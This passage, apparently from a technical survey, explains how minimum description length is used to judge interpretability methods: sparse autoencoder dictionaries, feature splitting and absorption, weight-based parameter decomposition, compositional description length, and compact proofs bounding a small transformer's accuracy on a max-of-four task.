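The 1,405 figure is a fairly loose upper bound, because naming 65 features one after another also conveys their order, which the receiver doesn't need. Specifying an unordered set of 65 takes log₂ C(25,000, 65), or about 648 bits instead of 950, which brings the total down to about 1,100.

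For the memorising extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so D is 50,257^128 and log₂ D is 1,999. With L0 at 1, the formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits per token, but they report 13,993. When a reader of the online version asked about this, one of the authors explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, whereas the formula adds the two numbers. The author pointed out that even 1,999 exceeds 1,405, so Bloom's SAE still has the shortest description of the three. But the correction reverses the order of the two extremes, since memorising now takes less than half as many bits as sending the raw activations.

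Leaving out the dictionary's description length is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. No real dataset contains 50,257^128 texts, so suppose instead that the dictionary has one entry for each token in a dataset of a billion tokens. Naming an entry takes about 30 bits, and the formula gives memorisation a description length of only 37 bits per token, 38 times shorter than that of Bloom's SAE. Including the dictionary reverses the ranking. If every number in the dictionary takes 7 bits, Bloom's dictionary takes 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. The memorised dictionary contains 768 numbers for every token, so it takes as many bits as sending the activations outright.

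| What the sender uses | Bits per token for the features | Bits per token for the dictionary, spread over a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAE | 1,405 | 0.13 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 |
| An entry for every possible 128-token text | 2,006 | more than 10^596 |
| An entry for every token in the dataset | 37 | 5,376 |

Testing on new data gives some protection against the case in the last row, because a stored example will seldom match a new activation to within a small ε. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend measuring the error on test data when the dataset is small. They concede that the GPT-2 comparison is unfair, since Bloom's SAE captures 93 per cent of the variance in the activations while the two extremes lose nothing.

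Before SAEs, *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) included the model's own parameters in the description length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea in training, with separate penalties for the coefficients that describe each sample and for every dictionary entry that any sample uses. The description length of an entry depends on the code used for directions. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) argue that MDL needs a class of models whose own length is well defined without reference to data, and they propose polynomials.

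### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs on the images and compared combinations of width and L0 that reached the same mean squared error on test images, about 0.015. Roughly 5 bits per nonzero activation was enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001.

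Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had long descriptions. Most of the bits encoded the values of the many active features, so the length grew in proportion to L0. Their features were small strokes that could belong to almost any digit, and at the extreme they resembled the dense patterns that principal component analysis produces. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because identifying the active features took many bits. Those features looked like whole digits, close to individual training images. They were also noisy, because Ayonrinde and colleagues had to stop training early to keep the SAEs from overfitting. A dictionary between these extremes had the shortest description, and its features were longish strokes that several digits could share.

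The MNIST result is better evidence for the criterion than the GPT-2 arithmetic, because every SAE reached the same error on unseen images. It shows that description length can be lowest at an intermediate grain on real data, where minimising L0 alone would have favoured whole digits as features. It is weaker evidence that strokes are the right features. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by eye, and they trained the SAEs on pixels rather than a network's activations, so the result does not test whether strokes match a network's computation. They also warn that the criterion cannot always exclude near-memorised solutions, because the outcome depends on the dataset and on ε.

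### When to split a feature

SAEs with larger dictionaries often divide a feature from a smaller SAE into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues take two examples from 2023 work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues. In the first, a small SAE had a single feature for mathematical terminology, while larger ones had separate features for quantifiers, category theory and so on. That split seems useful, but in the second example an SAE had dozens of features that all represented the letter P in different contexts, which seems to waste dictionary space.

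To find out when splitting features shortens the description, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two yes-or-no features, A and B, that can occur separately or together. One dictionary has an entry for each feature, and both entries are active when A and B occur together. The split dictionary has three entries, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both", and at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

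Suppose A and B each occur 10 per cent of the time. Each has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the two-entry dictionary takes 0.938 bits. If A and B are independent, they occur together 1 per cent of the time. A split dictionary has entries for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The first two each have a probability of 9 per cent and need 0.436 bits, and "both" needs 0.081 bits, for a total of 0.954 bits. Splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, so L0 favours the split dictionary, but description length narrowly favours the two-entry one.

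If A and B instead occur together 9 per cent of the time, so that one rarely appears without the other, the split dictionary takes 0.598 bits, while the two-entry dictionary still takes 0.938. Splitting is now better on both measures. The two dictionaries take the same number of bits when A and B occur together about 2.5 per cent of the time, a correlation of about 0.16.

| | A and B independent | A and B usually together |
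|---|---|---|
| Probability of both | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| L0, two entries | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0, three entries | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Bits, two entries | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits, three entries | 0.954 | 0.598 |
| Bits with the best joint code | 0.938 | 0.595 |

The bottom row of the table shows where this preference comes from. Coding the four possibilities (A alone, B alone, both or neither) jointly takes 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.595 bits in the other. These lengths are the same for both dictionaries, because either one tells the receiver which of A and B were present. Coding each feature separately takes extra bits whenever one feature carries information about another, because that information is sent twice. The two-entry dictionary needs no extra bits when A and B are independent. The three split features always carry a little information about each other, because if one is on the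 others must be off, and this adds 0.016 bits in the independent case. When A and B usually occur together, separate coding adds 0.343 bits to the two-entry dictionary but only 0.003 to the split dictionary.

When reconstruction error is equal, then, the dictionary whose features are closest to statistically independent scores best on this criterion. One grain has a lower bit count than the other only because of independent additivity. That assumption is reasonable if people read features one at a time, but a reader who understood A and B as a pair would have no reason to accept the ranking.

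In an SAE of fixed width, an entry for "both" takes the place of some other entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a new direction would mainly reduce the error, whereas an entry for "both" would mainly shorten the description. The split is therefore worth the space only if it saves more bits than the toy model suggests it needs to.

### Animals and birds

Sometimes one feature implies another, as being a bird implies being an animal. Suppose 10 per cent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. A flat dictionary can have features for "animal" and "bird", which both fire for birds, or for "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which never fire together. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree, in which the sender first transmits whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, transmits whether "bird" is active. The average length of this message is H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B|A),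 where H(p) is the average length needed to send a yes-or-no feature that is active with probability p, p_A is the probability of "animal" (here 0.1) and p_B|A is the probability of "bird" among animals (here 0.5).

| Dictionary | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird", coded separately | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.15 | 0.569 |

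The tree has the lowest description length, but minimizing L0 never favors it, so Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example to show how the two criteria differ. Independent additivity still holds as long as each feature has a single path to the root, because a person can read each tree on its own. The tree also lets the receiver choose the level of detail, since someone who cares only about animals can ignore the rest of the message.

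However, the tree in this example saves only 0.004 bits, or less than 1 per cent, over the dictionary with "animal other than a bird". Among flat dictionaries, which are what ordinary SAEs have, the one with the shortest description also has the lowest L0. That dictionary has a defect that Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire wherever a more specific feature has taken over. In one of their examples, a feature for tokens that start with S fires on 95 per cent of them and fails on an arbitrary 5 per cent. Someone who relied on that feature would have a false idea of what the network represents. Replacing L0 with description length does not remove the incentive for absorption unless the encoder and decoder have the tree built in.

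Several groups have since built hierarchical SAEs. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) explicitly models parent and child concepts in an SAE for language models, and *Tree SAE* (2026) tests its own hierarchy for absorption and splitting, using features that detect a word's first letter. Matryoshka SAEs instead nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train them all together. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight metrics, including absorption, though they did slightly worse on the usual trade-off between L0 and error. But in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs were less interpretable than ordinary SAEs cut down to the same sizes, although they reconstructed a language model's activations better.

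### Tests since 2024

If description length is a good way to choose an SAE, the SAE with the shortest description should also do well on other measures of quality. Karvonen and colleagues assembled much of what is needed to test this on language models. They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics, such as how well single features detect known concepts and how cleanly a researcher can change one fact without disturbing others. Description length is not one of the eight, although Ayonrinde is a co-author. Their results do support the complaint that motivated using description length, because lower error at a given L0 did not reliably improve the other metrics.

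Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, doubt that any score built only from brevity and accuracy will find interpretable features. They measure brevity by L0, not bits, and add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which is the extent to which each feature mixes several concepts. In one of their toy models, an SAE has room for two features but the data contain three concepts, i, j and k. It can represent j and k and drop i, or it can merge i and j into one feature and keep k. With both features allowed to fire at once, merging gives a lower error exactly when

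p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk,

where each term is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. The left side covers the cases in which j occurs with i, and the right side covers those in which j occurs without it. Merging therefore wins whenever i is present in more than half the cases of j.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that this depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation. If i and j are independent, and so uncorrelated, but each occurs 60 per cent of the time, merging them still beats keeping either one alone with k. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' model, by contrast, a combined feature shortens the description only if A and B occur together sufficiently more often than chance. The two models use different units of length, and Mencattini and colleagues' SAE has too few features for the concepts, while Ayonrinde and colleagues' has enough. Still, both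 favour combined features when concepts usually appear together, though a person might want those concepts kept apart.

Mencattini and colleagues also test whether existing metrics detect this problem in real SAEs. Their theory implies that the lowest achievable polysemanticity cannot rise when an SAE is allowed more active features or more error. They compared pairs of SAEs trained on Gemma, one with tighter limits than the other. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature and then predicts where it will fire. For one common type of SAE, the resulting scores contradicted the theory in 89 per cent of pairs, whereas random scores would do so in half. The best metric they tried, which measures how well a few features detect a known concept, contradicted it in 35 per cent.

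They conclude that the metrics are poor measures of polysemanticity. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE within each limit, and nobody trained these SAEs to minimize mixed features. Either way, researchers who want to validate description length on language models have no settled measure of interpretability to compare it with.

Researchers also disagree about whether to look for one best SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares features across SAEs of different sizes and finds that larger ones contain both new features and variants of features from smaller ones. It recommends trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. In the online discussion of Ayonrinde and colleagues' MDL method, one of them favoured a single SAE, perhaps with a hierarchy inside it for people who want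 a coarser view. Another participant asked whether one SAE might have lower error at a small bit budget and another at a larger one. If so, the better SAE depends on the tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected this, at least when every feature has the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Sharkey and Pearce from the 2024 work, set the tolerance by measuring how much error is acceptable for different tasks. They applied description length to DINOv3, a vision model, instead of a language model. They degraded its activations step by step and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until the degraded activations captured only about 80 per cent of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90 per cent. For their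 main comparison, they accepted a 20 per cent loss of variance.

They wanted to know whether a feature should be a single direction, as in an SAE, or a block of b directions that switch on together. A block can represent a concept that varies, such as the orientation of a curve, which an SAE tends to chop into many narrow features. Their description length has four parts:

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N.

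These are the bits needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active, the coordinates within those blocks, and the residual r that the blocks leave unexplained, plus the bits needed to encode the dictionary D, spread over N tokens. The formula includes the dictionary bits that the 2024 calculation left out. It also doesn't require every direction to have its own code. With 8,192 blocks of three directions and 16 blocks active, naming the active blocks takes about 164 bits. An SAE with the same 24,576 directions and the same 48 active would need about 497 bits to name them individually.

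Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries of three kinds. For the kind in which the directions within a block are at right angles, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity they tried. Larger blocks leave a smaller residual but have more coordinates to transmit, and the total description length was lowest at two to four directions. In a separate measurement, they found that even when blocks could use up to 16 directions, most of their variation stayed within two to four.

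The best block size was less clear for another kind of dictionary, which does not force the directions apart. It was one, two or three depending on the settings, and a block of one is an ordinary SAE feature. The description lengths are estimates of what a code would achieve, because they come from applying a formula for normally distributed data to the measured variances. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and that they tried only a coarse set of sizes. They trust the finding that some grouping shortens the description, but not any particular number of directions per block.

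## Description length of weights and of whole decompositions

A dictionary of directions, single or in blocks, describes what a network represents at one layer, but not how earlier layers compute that layer's activations or how later layers use them. The weights determine both, so some researchers now look for a network's parts in the weights. They try to divide the weights into pieces so that any one input needs only a few, and they measure an explanation's length by the pieces it uses.

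### Dividing up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ*. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, searches for components P₁ to P_C, each a vector of the same size, that add up to θ*. Suppose weights scattered over many neurons and several layers store the fact that the sky is blue. Those weights could still form a single component, and removing it would change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

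Besides adding up to the original weights, the components should be simple, and any one input should need few of them. Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices. The description length for an input x is

L(x) = Σ [log₂ C + α Σ rank(P_c,l)],

where the outer sum covers the components c that are active on x and the inner sum covers the layers l. Naming an active component takes log₂ C bits, just as naming an active feature does in an SAE. The other term charges α bits for each rank of the component, which pays for stating how strongly that piece affects the output.

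Describing two rank-one matrices that are always active together takes 2 log₂ C + 2α bits if they are separate components, but only log₂ C + 2α if they are merged into one. If they are rarely active together, merging them wastes α bits whenever only one is active. The value of α therefore controls how finely the network is decomposed. At α = 0 everything merges into a single component, which is the original network, and as α grows without limit every component ends up with rank one. Braun and colleagues derive α as a number of bits but in practice treat it as a setting the researcher chooses.

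Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, cannot minimise this length directly, because the number of active components and their ranks change in whole steps. Braun and colleagues train on three smoother quantities instead:

- The first loss is the squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components.
- For the second, they estimate from gradients how much each component affects the output on a given input. They run the network with only the k most influential components and penalise any change in the output.
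- The third adds up the singular values of the active components' matrices, each raised to a power below one. Singular values measure the size of a matrix's rank-one pieces, so this penalty pushes small pieces to zero and lowers the rank.

The second loss departs furthest from the formula. The researcher chooses k, the number of components used for each input, in advance, and training minimises the error at that k, whereas description length is supposed to determine how many components an input needs.

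Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions, and a larger version compresses 40 into ten. The natural parts are the columns of the weight matrix, one per feature. The components the method found pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were 7 to 11 per cent too small. Another network uses 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function. But on a network that the researchers had built by hand, minor changes to the settings produced very different results, and they describe the run they present as cherry-picked.

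### Testing the pieces with random ablations

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced most of these stand-ins. In the earlier method, every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The new method divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so it needs no separate penalty on rank. It also drops k and instead trains a small function to predict each subcomponent's causal importance for a given input, a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and penalises both any resulting change in the output and high values of g. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can be scaled by any amount from 0 to 1 without affecting the output. The paper leaves grouping subcomponents into larger components to later work.

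On the first toy networks, the second method's components were within about 1 per cent of the right size. On the network with 50 neurons, the first method had split the output matrix into 100 components, one per function, but the second found a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the second result is correct and attribute the first to a poor choice of k.

The mistaken split would have scored better on the length formula alone. Describing one rank-one part out of 100 takes log₂ 100 + α bits, or 6.6 + α, while a rank-50 component that is always active takes 50α. The split is shorter unless α is below 0.14. It fails because 100 directions cannot all be perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space, so parts that should be idle still affect the result. The random ablations reveal this effect, which the bit count does not measure.

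Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, found another way a short description can mislead. They decomposed GPT-2 on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. With so few examples, training can use the idle subcomponents to build a new computation that is smaller than the network's own, so the description gets shorter but no longer describes GPT-2. They countered this by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that the subcomponents also had to work alongside the original weights.

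### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which they trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back.

Random ablations seldom find the most damaging combination, so the 2026 method adds an optimiser that searches for the mixture of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that changes the output most. Training penalises that change too. A decomposition could, for example, have a separate component for every training input, which reproduces the right output on that input and counts as important nowhere else, plus one last component that makes them all sum to the network's weights. Every input would then need only one component, but the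 decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Switching on the components that belong to other inputs would make it fail. This test guards against memorisation, as the dictionary's description length did for SAEs. When Bushnaq and colleagues count bits to group their subcomponents, they leave the dictionary out, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for SAEs.

The method also penalizes one subcomponent that is important half the time slightly more than two that are each important a quarter of the time. Otherwise a single rank-one matrix could serve two unrelated circuits with no added penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this by counting the bits needed to store a subcomponent. Rounding errors in a subcomponent do harm each time the network uses it, so a frequently used one needs more precise numbers, and the precision required grows with the logarithm of the number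 of uses. They say they settled on this form of the penalty largely by trial and error.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Identifying those 205 takes about 2,720 bits, at log₂ 9,972 ≈ 13.3 bits each, not counting the bits needed to describe what each subcomponent contains.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Share of the original training compute that reaches the same loss |
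|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

A model reduced to its important subcomponents therefore predicts text about as well as the original did 12 per cent of the way through training. The subcomponents counted as unimportant at a given token account for nearly all the difference between the second and last rows, so together they matter a good deal.

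The adversarial test shows the same thing more clearly. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful mixture, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, while guessing evenly among all the tokens in the vocabulary would give at most 16. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but not complete robustness, because in theory idle circuits each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an unrestricted search could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations a researcher would realistically perform.

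The evidence on grain is more encouraging, because the weights seem to limit how finely this method can divide them. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by that experiment's count. They compared this with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer's computation with a few active features from a large dictionary. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, as the transcoders kept splitting their features.

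The two methods are closer on accuracy. When each used its usual training objective, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders at the same sparsity. With matched objectives, the best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for, raising the loss by 0.23 compared with 0.42 for the decomposition. Under other conditions, the same kind of transcoder raised the loss by about 3, while the decomposition's loss hardly changed. Transcoders trained together had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves prediction but does not describe the original model.

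α matters again when subcomponents are grouped. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and two rank-one subcomponents are important equally often. By the formula in the 2026 paper, at α = 1 merging them shortens the description if one is important in at least 13 per cent of the cases where the other is. At α = 20 the threshold is 75 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and mostly interpreted the subcomponents without grouping them.

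They also concede a more basic limitation. They want a short description of the computation, and the description length of the weights it uses is "merely a proxy measure" for how short that description can be. Someone who knew which 205 rank-one matrices mattered would still have to work out how they interact through the model's nonlinear functions. Rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity even for a single matrix, as the matrix shared by two circuits shows, and Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general measure to replace it.

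### The cost of wiring and the cost of understanding

Gauderis and colleagues count the connections between parts as well as the parts. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box carries out one piece of the computation. Its representation complexity is

L_rep = L(wiring) + Σ L(part),

the bits needed to describe the diagram plus the bits needed to describe what each box computes. Dividing a box usually makes the parts simpler and the wiring longer.

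Their worked example is a linear classifier that scores two animals and two colours from 64 input numbers. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16. As a single box, the classifier has 256 weights and a description length of 2,096 bits. A version with three boxes takes 1,824 bits. It first condenses 32 of the inputs into four hidden quantities, which feed into both the animal scores and the colour scores. Removing the unnecessary link from the hidden quantities to the colour scores shortens the description to 1,744 bits and separates the two tasks.

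A short diagram can still consist of parts that nobody understands. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to describe how the functions of the boxes relate to human concepts. It depends on who is doing the interpreting. The sum L_rep + L_int is the compositional description length, and Gauderis and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the length of the explanation:

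L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int.

The proof has two steps. First, applying the interpretation method to the network's function produces the explanation, so the explanation need not take longer to describe than the method and the function together. Second, the function need not take longer to describe than its parts and how they are connected.

The left-hand side depends only on the function and the interpretation method, so a rewrite that preserves the function exactly cannot change it if the method stays the same. Shortening the decomposition therefore tightens the bound and gives a person a shorter route to the explanation, but does not make the explanation itself shorter in principle.

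The parsimony criterion follows by comparing the sum before and after a rewrite. A rewrite that shortens the representation improves the total, or at least leaves it unchanged, exactly when

fall in L_rep ≥ rise in L_int.

### When the criterion rejects a shorter decomposition

Suppose the 4 × 32 matrix that produces the four hidden quantities in the 1,744-bit classifier has rank two. Two smaller matrices can replace it, one that condenses the 32 inputs into two new quantities and one that expands those two into the original four. Together they have 64 + 8 = 72 weights instead of 128, which saves 448 bits. The extra box and wire take 32 bits, so the representation shrinks by 416 bits to 1,328, and the classifier's outputs stay the same.

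Understanding the new version requires making sense of the two new quantities. Suppose naming one of 1,024 familiar concepts takes 10 bits. A quantity that matches no familiar concept must be described by how it depends on each of the 32 inputs, which takes 256 bits at 8 bits per input.

| The two new quantities | Fall in L_rep | Rise in L_int | Change in total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match a concept | 416 | 20 | −396 | Accept |
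| One matches a concept | 416 | 266 | −150 | Accept |
| Neither matches a concept | 416 | 512 | +96 | Reject |

The diagram and the weights are the same in all three rows, so whether the shorter decomposition is better depends only on the last column, the length of the description relating the parts to concepts. Those lengths are invented, and we cannot use the criterion to compare the decompositions until someone supplies real ones.

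### Does compression always help?

Gauderis and colleagues state a condition under which no one needs to measure L_int. They call a code comonotonic if, whenever one decomposition is at least as short as another under that code, it is also at least as easy to interpret. Under such a code, every rewrite that shortens the representation satisfies the parsimony criterion.

The result is correct but almost immediate. If L_rep falls and the code guarantees that L_int does not rise, their sum must fall. The assumption is stronger than necessary, because the criterion allows L_int to rise by as much as L_rep falls. Checking that a code is comonotonic also requires already knowing which decompositions are easier to interpret, which the code was meant to make unnecessary.

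In the last row of the table, the new version is shorter but harder to interpret, so the code that uses 8 bits per weight is not comonotonic, as Gauderis and colleagues themselves say. A comonotonic code would have to give the new version a longer description than the 1,744 bits of the old one. The theorem would then hold because the rewrite, which is a counterexample under the current code, would no longer count as compression.

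To be useful in practice, compression needs a code that approximates human understanding without consulting people about every decomposition. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical representations. They rely on a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its subject. They also cite practical cases in which compressed networks were easier to interpret. These are reasons to try such a code, but they do not establish that it is comonotonic.

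Gauderis and colleagues reply that their theorems do not assume the conjecture is true. They argue that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, a comonotonic code will not give a shorter representation, so the failure to compress is informative. That inference works only if the code is comonotonic and the search for rewrites is thorough. With a penalty on rank or on the number of active parts, failure to compress could also mean that the penalty tracks human understanding poorly, or that training missed a better decomposition.

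## Proving a network's accuracy from an explanation of how it works

An explanation's description length does not guarantee anything about how the network behaves. Researchers who score a sparse autoencoder or a set of weight components this way also measure its error, but only on the inputs and ablations they try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

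The project began as an attempt to get guarantees about neural networks. Gross says in the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that it became a way to measure explanations because proofs about networks are so hard to get.

### A program and an argument about it

The theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, f is a score, and the average E runs over a stated distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues let f be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they weight all inputs equally. The left-hand side is then the network's accuracy.

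The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that C never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. Running C on the trained network gives b, and Q together with a record of that run proves the theorem that the network's accuracy is at least b.

The explanation guides the design of C, but Q holds even if the explanation is false. Suppose someone designs C on the assumption that a network ignores the order of its inputs. If they run C on a network that does depend on order, the bound will still be valid, but it will be low and perhaps zero. A program like this is a verifier because its bound is valid whether or not the explanation is true.

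Q is much shorter than the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues approximate the length of a proof by the amount of computation needed to run C. They measure both how fast this computation grows with the size of the network and its inputs, and how many floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on) it takes for the networks they study. These two measures do not always rank proofs in the same order. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy, so a perfect bound has a tightness of 1.

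Only the time it takes to check a proof counts. In the AXRP interview, Gross explains that this excludes the time someone spends studying the network or searching for the proof. A proof can therefore include a table that took a lot of work to find, provided that C can check it quickly.

### Brute force and the empty proof

The longest proof worth considering is brute force, in which C runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. The bound equals the true accuracy, but the proof uses no understanding of how the network works. The empty proof, at the other extreme, uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below zero. It requires no computation, and its bound holds for any network.

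Running the network on only some of the inputs gives a bound in between. If the network is right on half of all inputs, running it on just those inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50 per cent. So even without any understanding of the network, the bound rises in a straight line with the length of the proof until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation could give a higher bound for a proof of the same length.

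Testing a network on every possible input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that in the worst case a sound black-box method needs a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token texts.

### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

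A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it sorts them into groups and bounds the network's worst performance on each group. An explanation of how the network works suggests which inputs to group together and which parts of the network can be ignored.

Researchers usually test whether they can ignore part of a network by ablating it. They replace the part's values, for example with zeros, averages or values from randomly chosen inputs, and check whether the network still performs well. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whichever of their possible values would hurt performance most.

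Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer 8 points ahead of its closest rival, and the unexplained parts can shift that lead by at most 5 points. Then the network must be right, and we can prove this without knowing what the unexplained parts do. If the lead is only 4 points, C has to count the answer as wrong, even if the unexplained parts really shift the lead by a fraction of a point. The resulting bound never overstates the network's accuracy, but it is often too low.

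Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial test of weight components also searches for damaging values, but it does so step by step and can miss the worst combination. A pessimal ablation avoids this problem by using a limit that no combination can exceed.

### Finding the largest of four tokens

Gross and colleagues tried this on a deliberately simple task. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to report the largest of four tokens. The tokens are whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Four tokens was the longest input for which they could feasibly run the brute-force proof. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

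Each network has a single layer with one attention head. The head gives every token in the sequence a score that depends mainly on that token and the last one. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with a token of score a getting a weight proportional to e^a. The head combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights, and the network adds the result to a direct contribution from the last token. The output is 64 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross reports that the input 40, 62, 3, 0 produces logits of 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

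Apart from softmax, the network only multiplies matrices and adds the results. Five tables are therefore enough to work out everything it does:

- The attention matrix has a score for every pair of last token and attended token (64 × 64).
- The copying matrix has the amount that each attended token adds to each logit (64 × 64).
- The direct path has the amount that each last token adds to each logit without going through the head (64 × 64).
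- Two smaller tables have the effects of a token's position on the scores (64 × 4) and on the logits (4 × 64).

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger tokens and copies whatever it attends to. The attention matrix is the clearest evidence. Its largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next largest about 13, so a single rank-one piece accounts for almost all of it:

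score(last token q, attended token k) ≈ 7,800 × u(q) × v(k).

The value of u is nearly the same for every last token, about 0.124, while v(k) rises steadily with k. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the attended token. After the network scales the scores for softmax, each increase of one in token size adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4. If a sequence contains one 62, one 61 and two much smaller tokens, the 62 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 61 gets nearly all the rest.

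In the copying matrix, each token from about 7 upwards adds more to its own logit than to any other. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of tokens below 7. The other three tables have little effect. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, the average accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 99.93 per cent.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. According to the AXRP interview, Gross started with a limit on computation, such as one that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. He then worked out which distinctions between inputs the proof could make within that limit, so the limit determined how coarse the proof was.

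### Three kinds of token instead of four positions

The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion, and gives the exact average accuracy of 0.9992. The next proof takes about 2^25 operations, or 34 million, and gives a lower bound of 0.953. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

Its main saving comes from the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Choose some wrong answer as a rival to the right one. For the token at position i, let vᵢ be the lead the rival would get from the head if that token received all the attention, and let wᵢ be e raised to the token's attention score. The rival's lead from the head is then

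s = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The network is right if every rival's total lead is negative, once the direct path is included.

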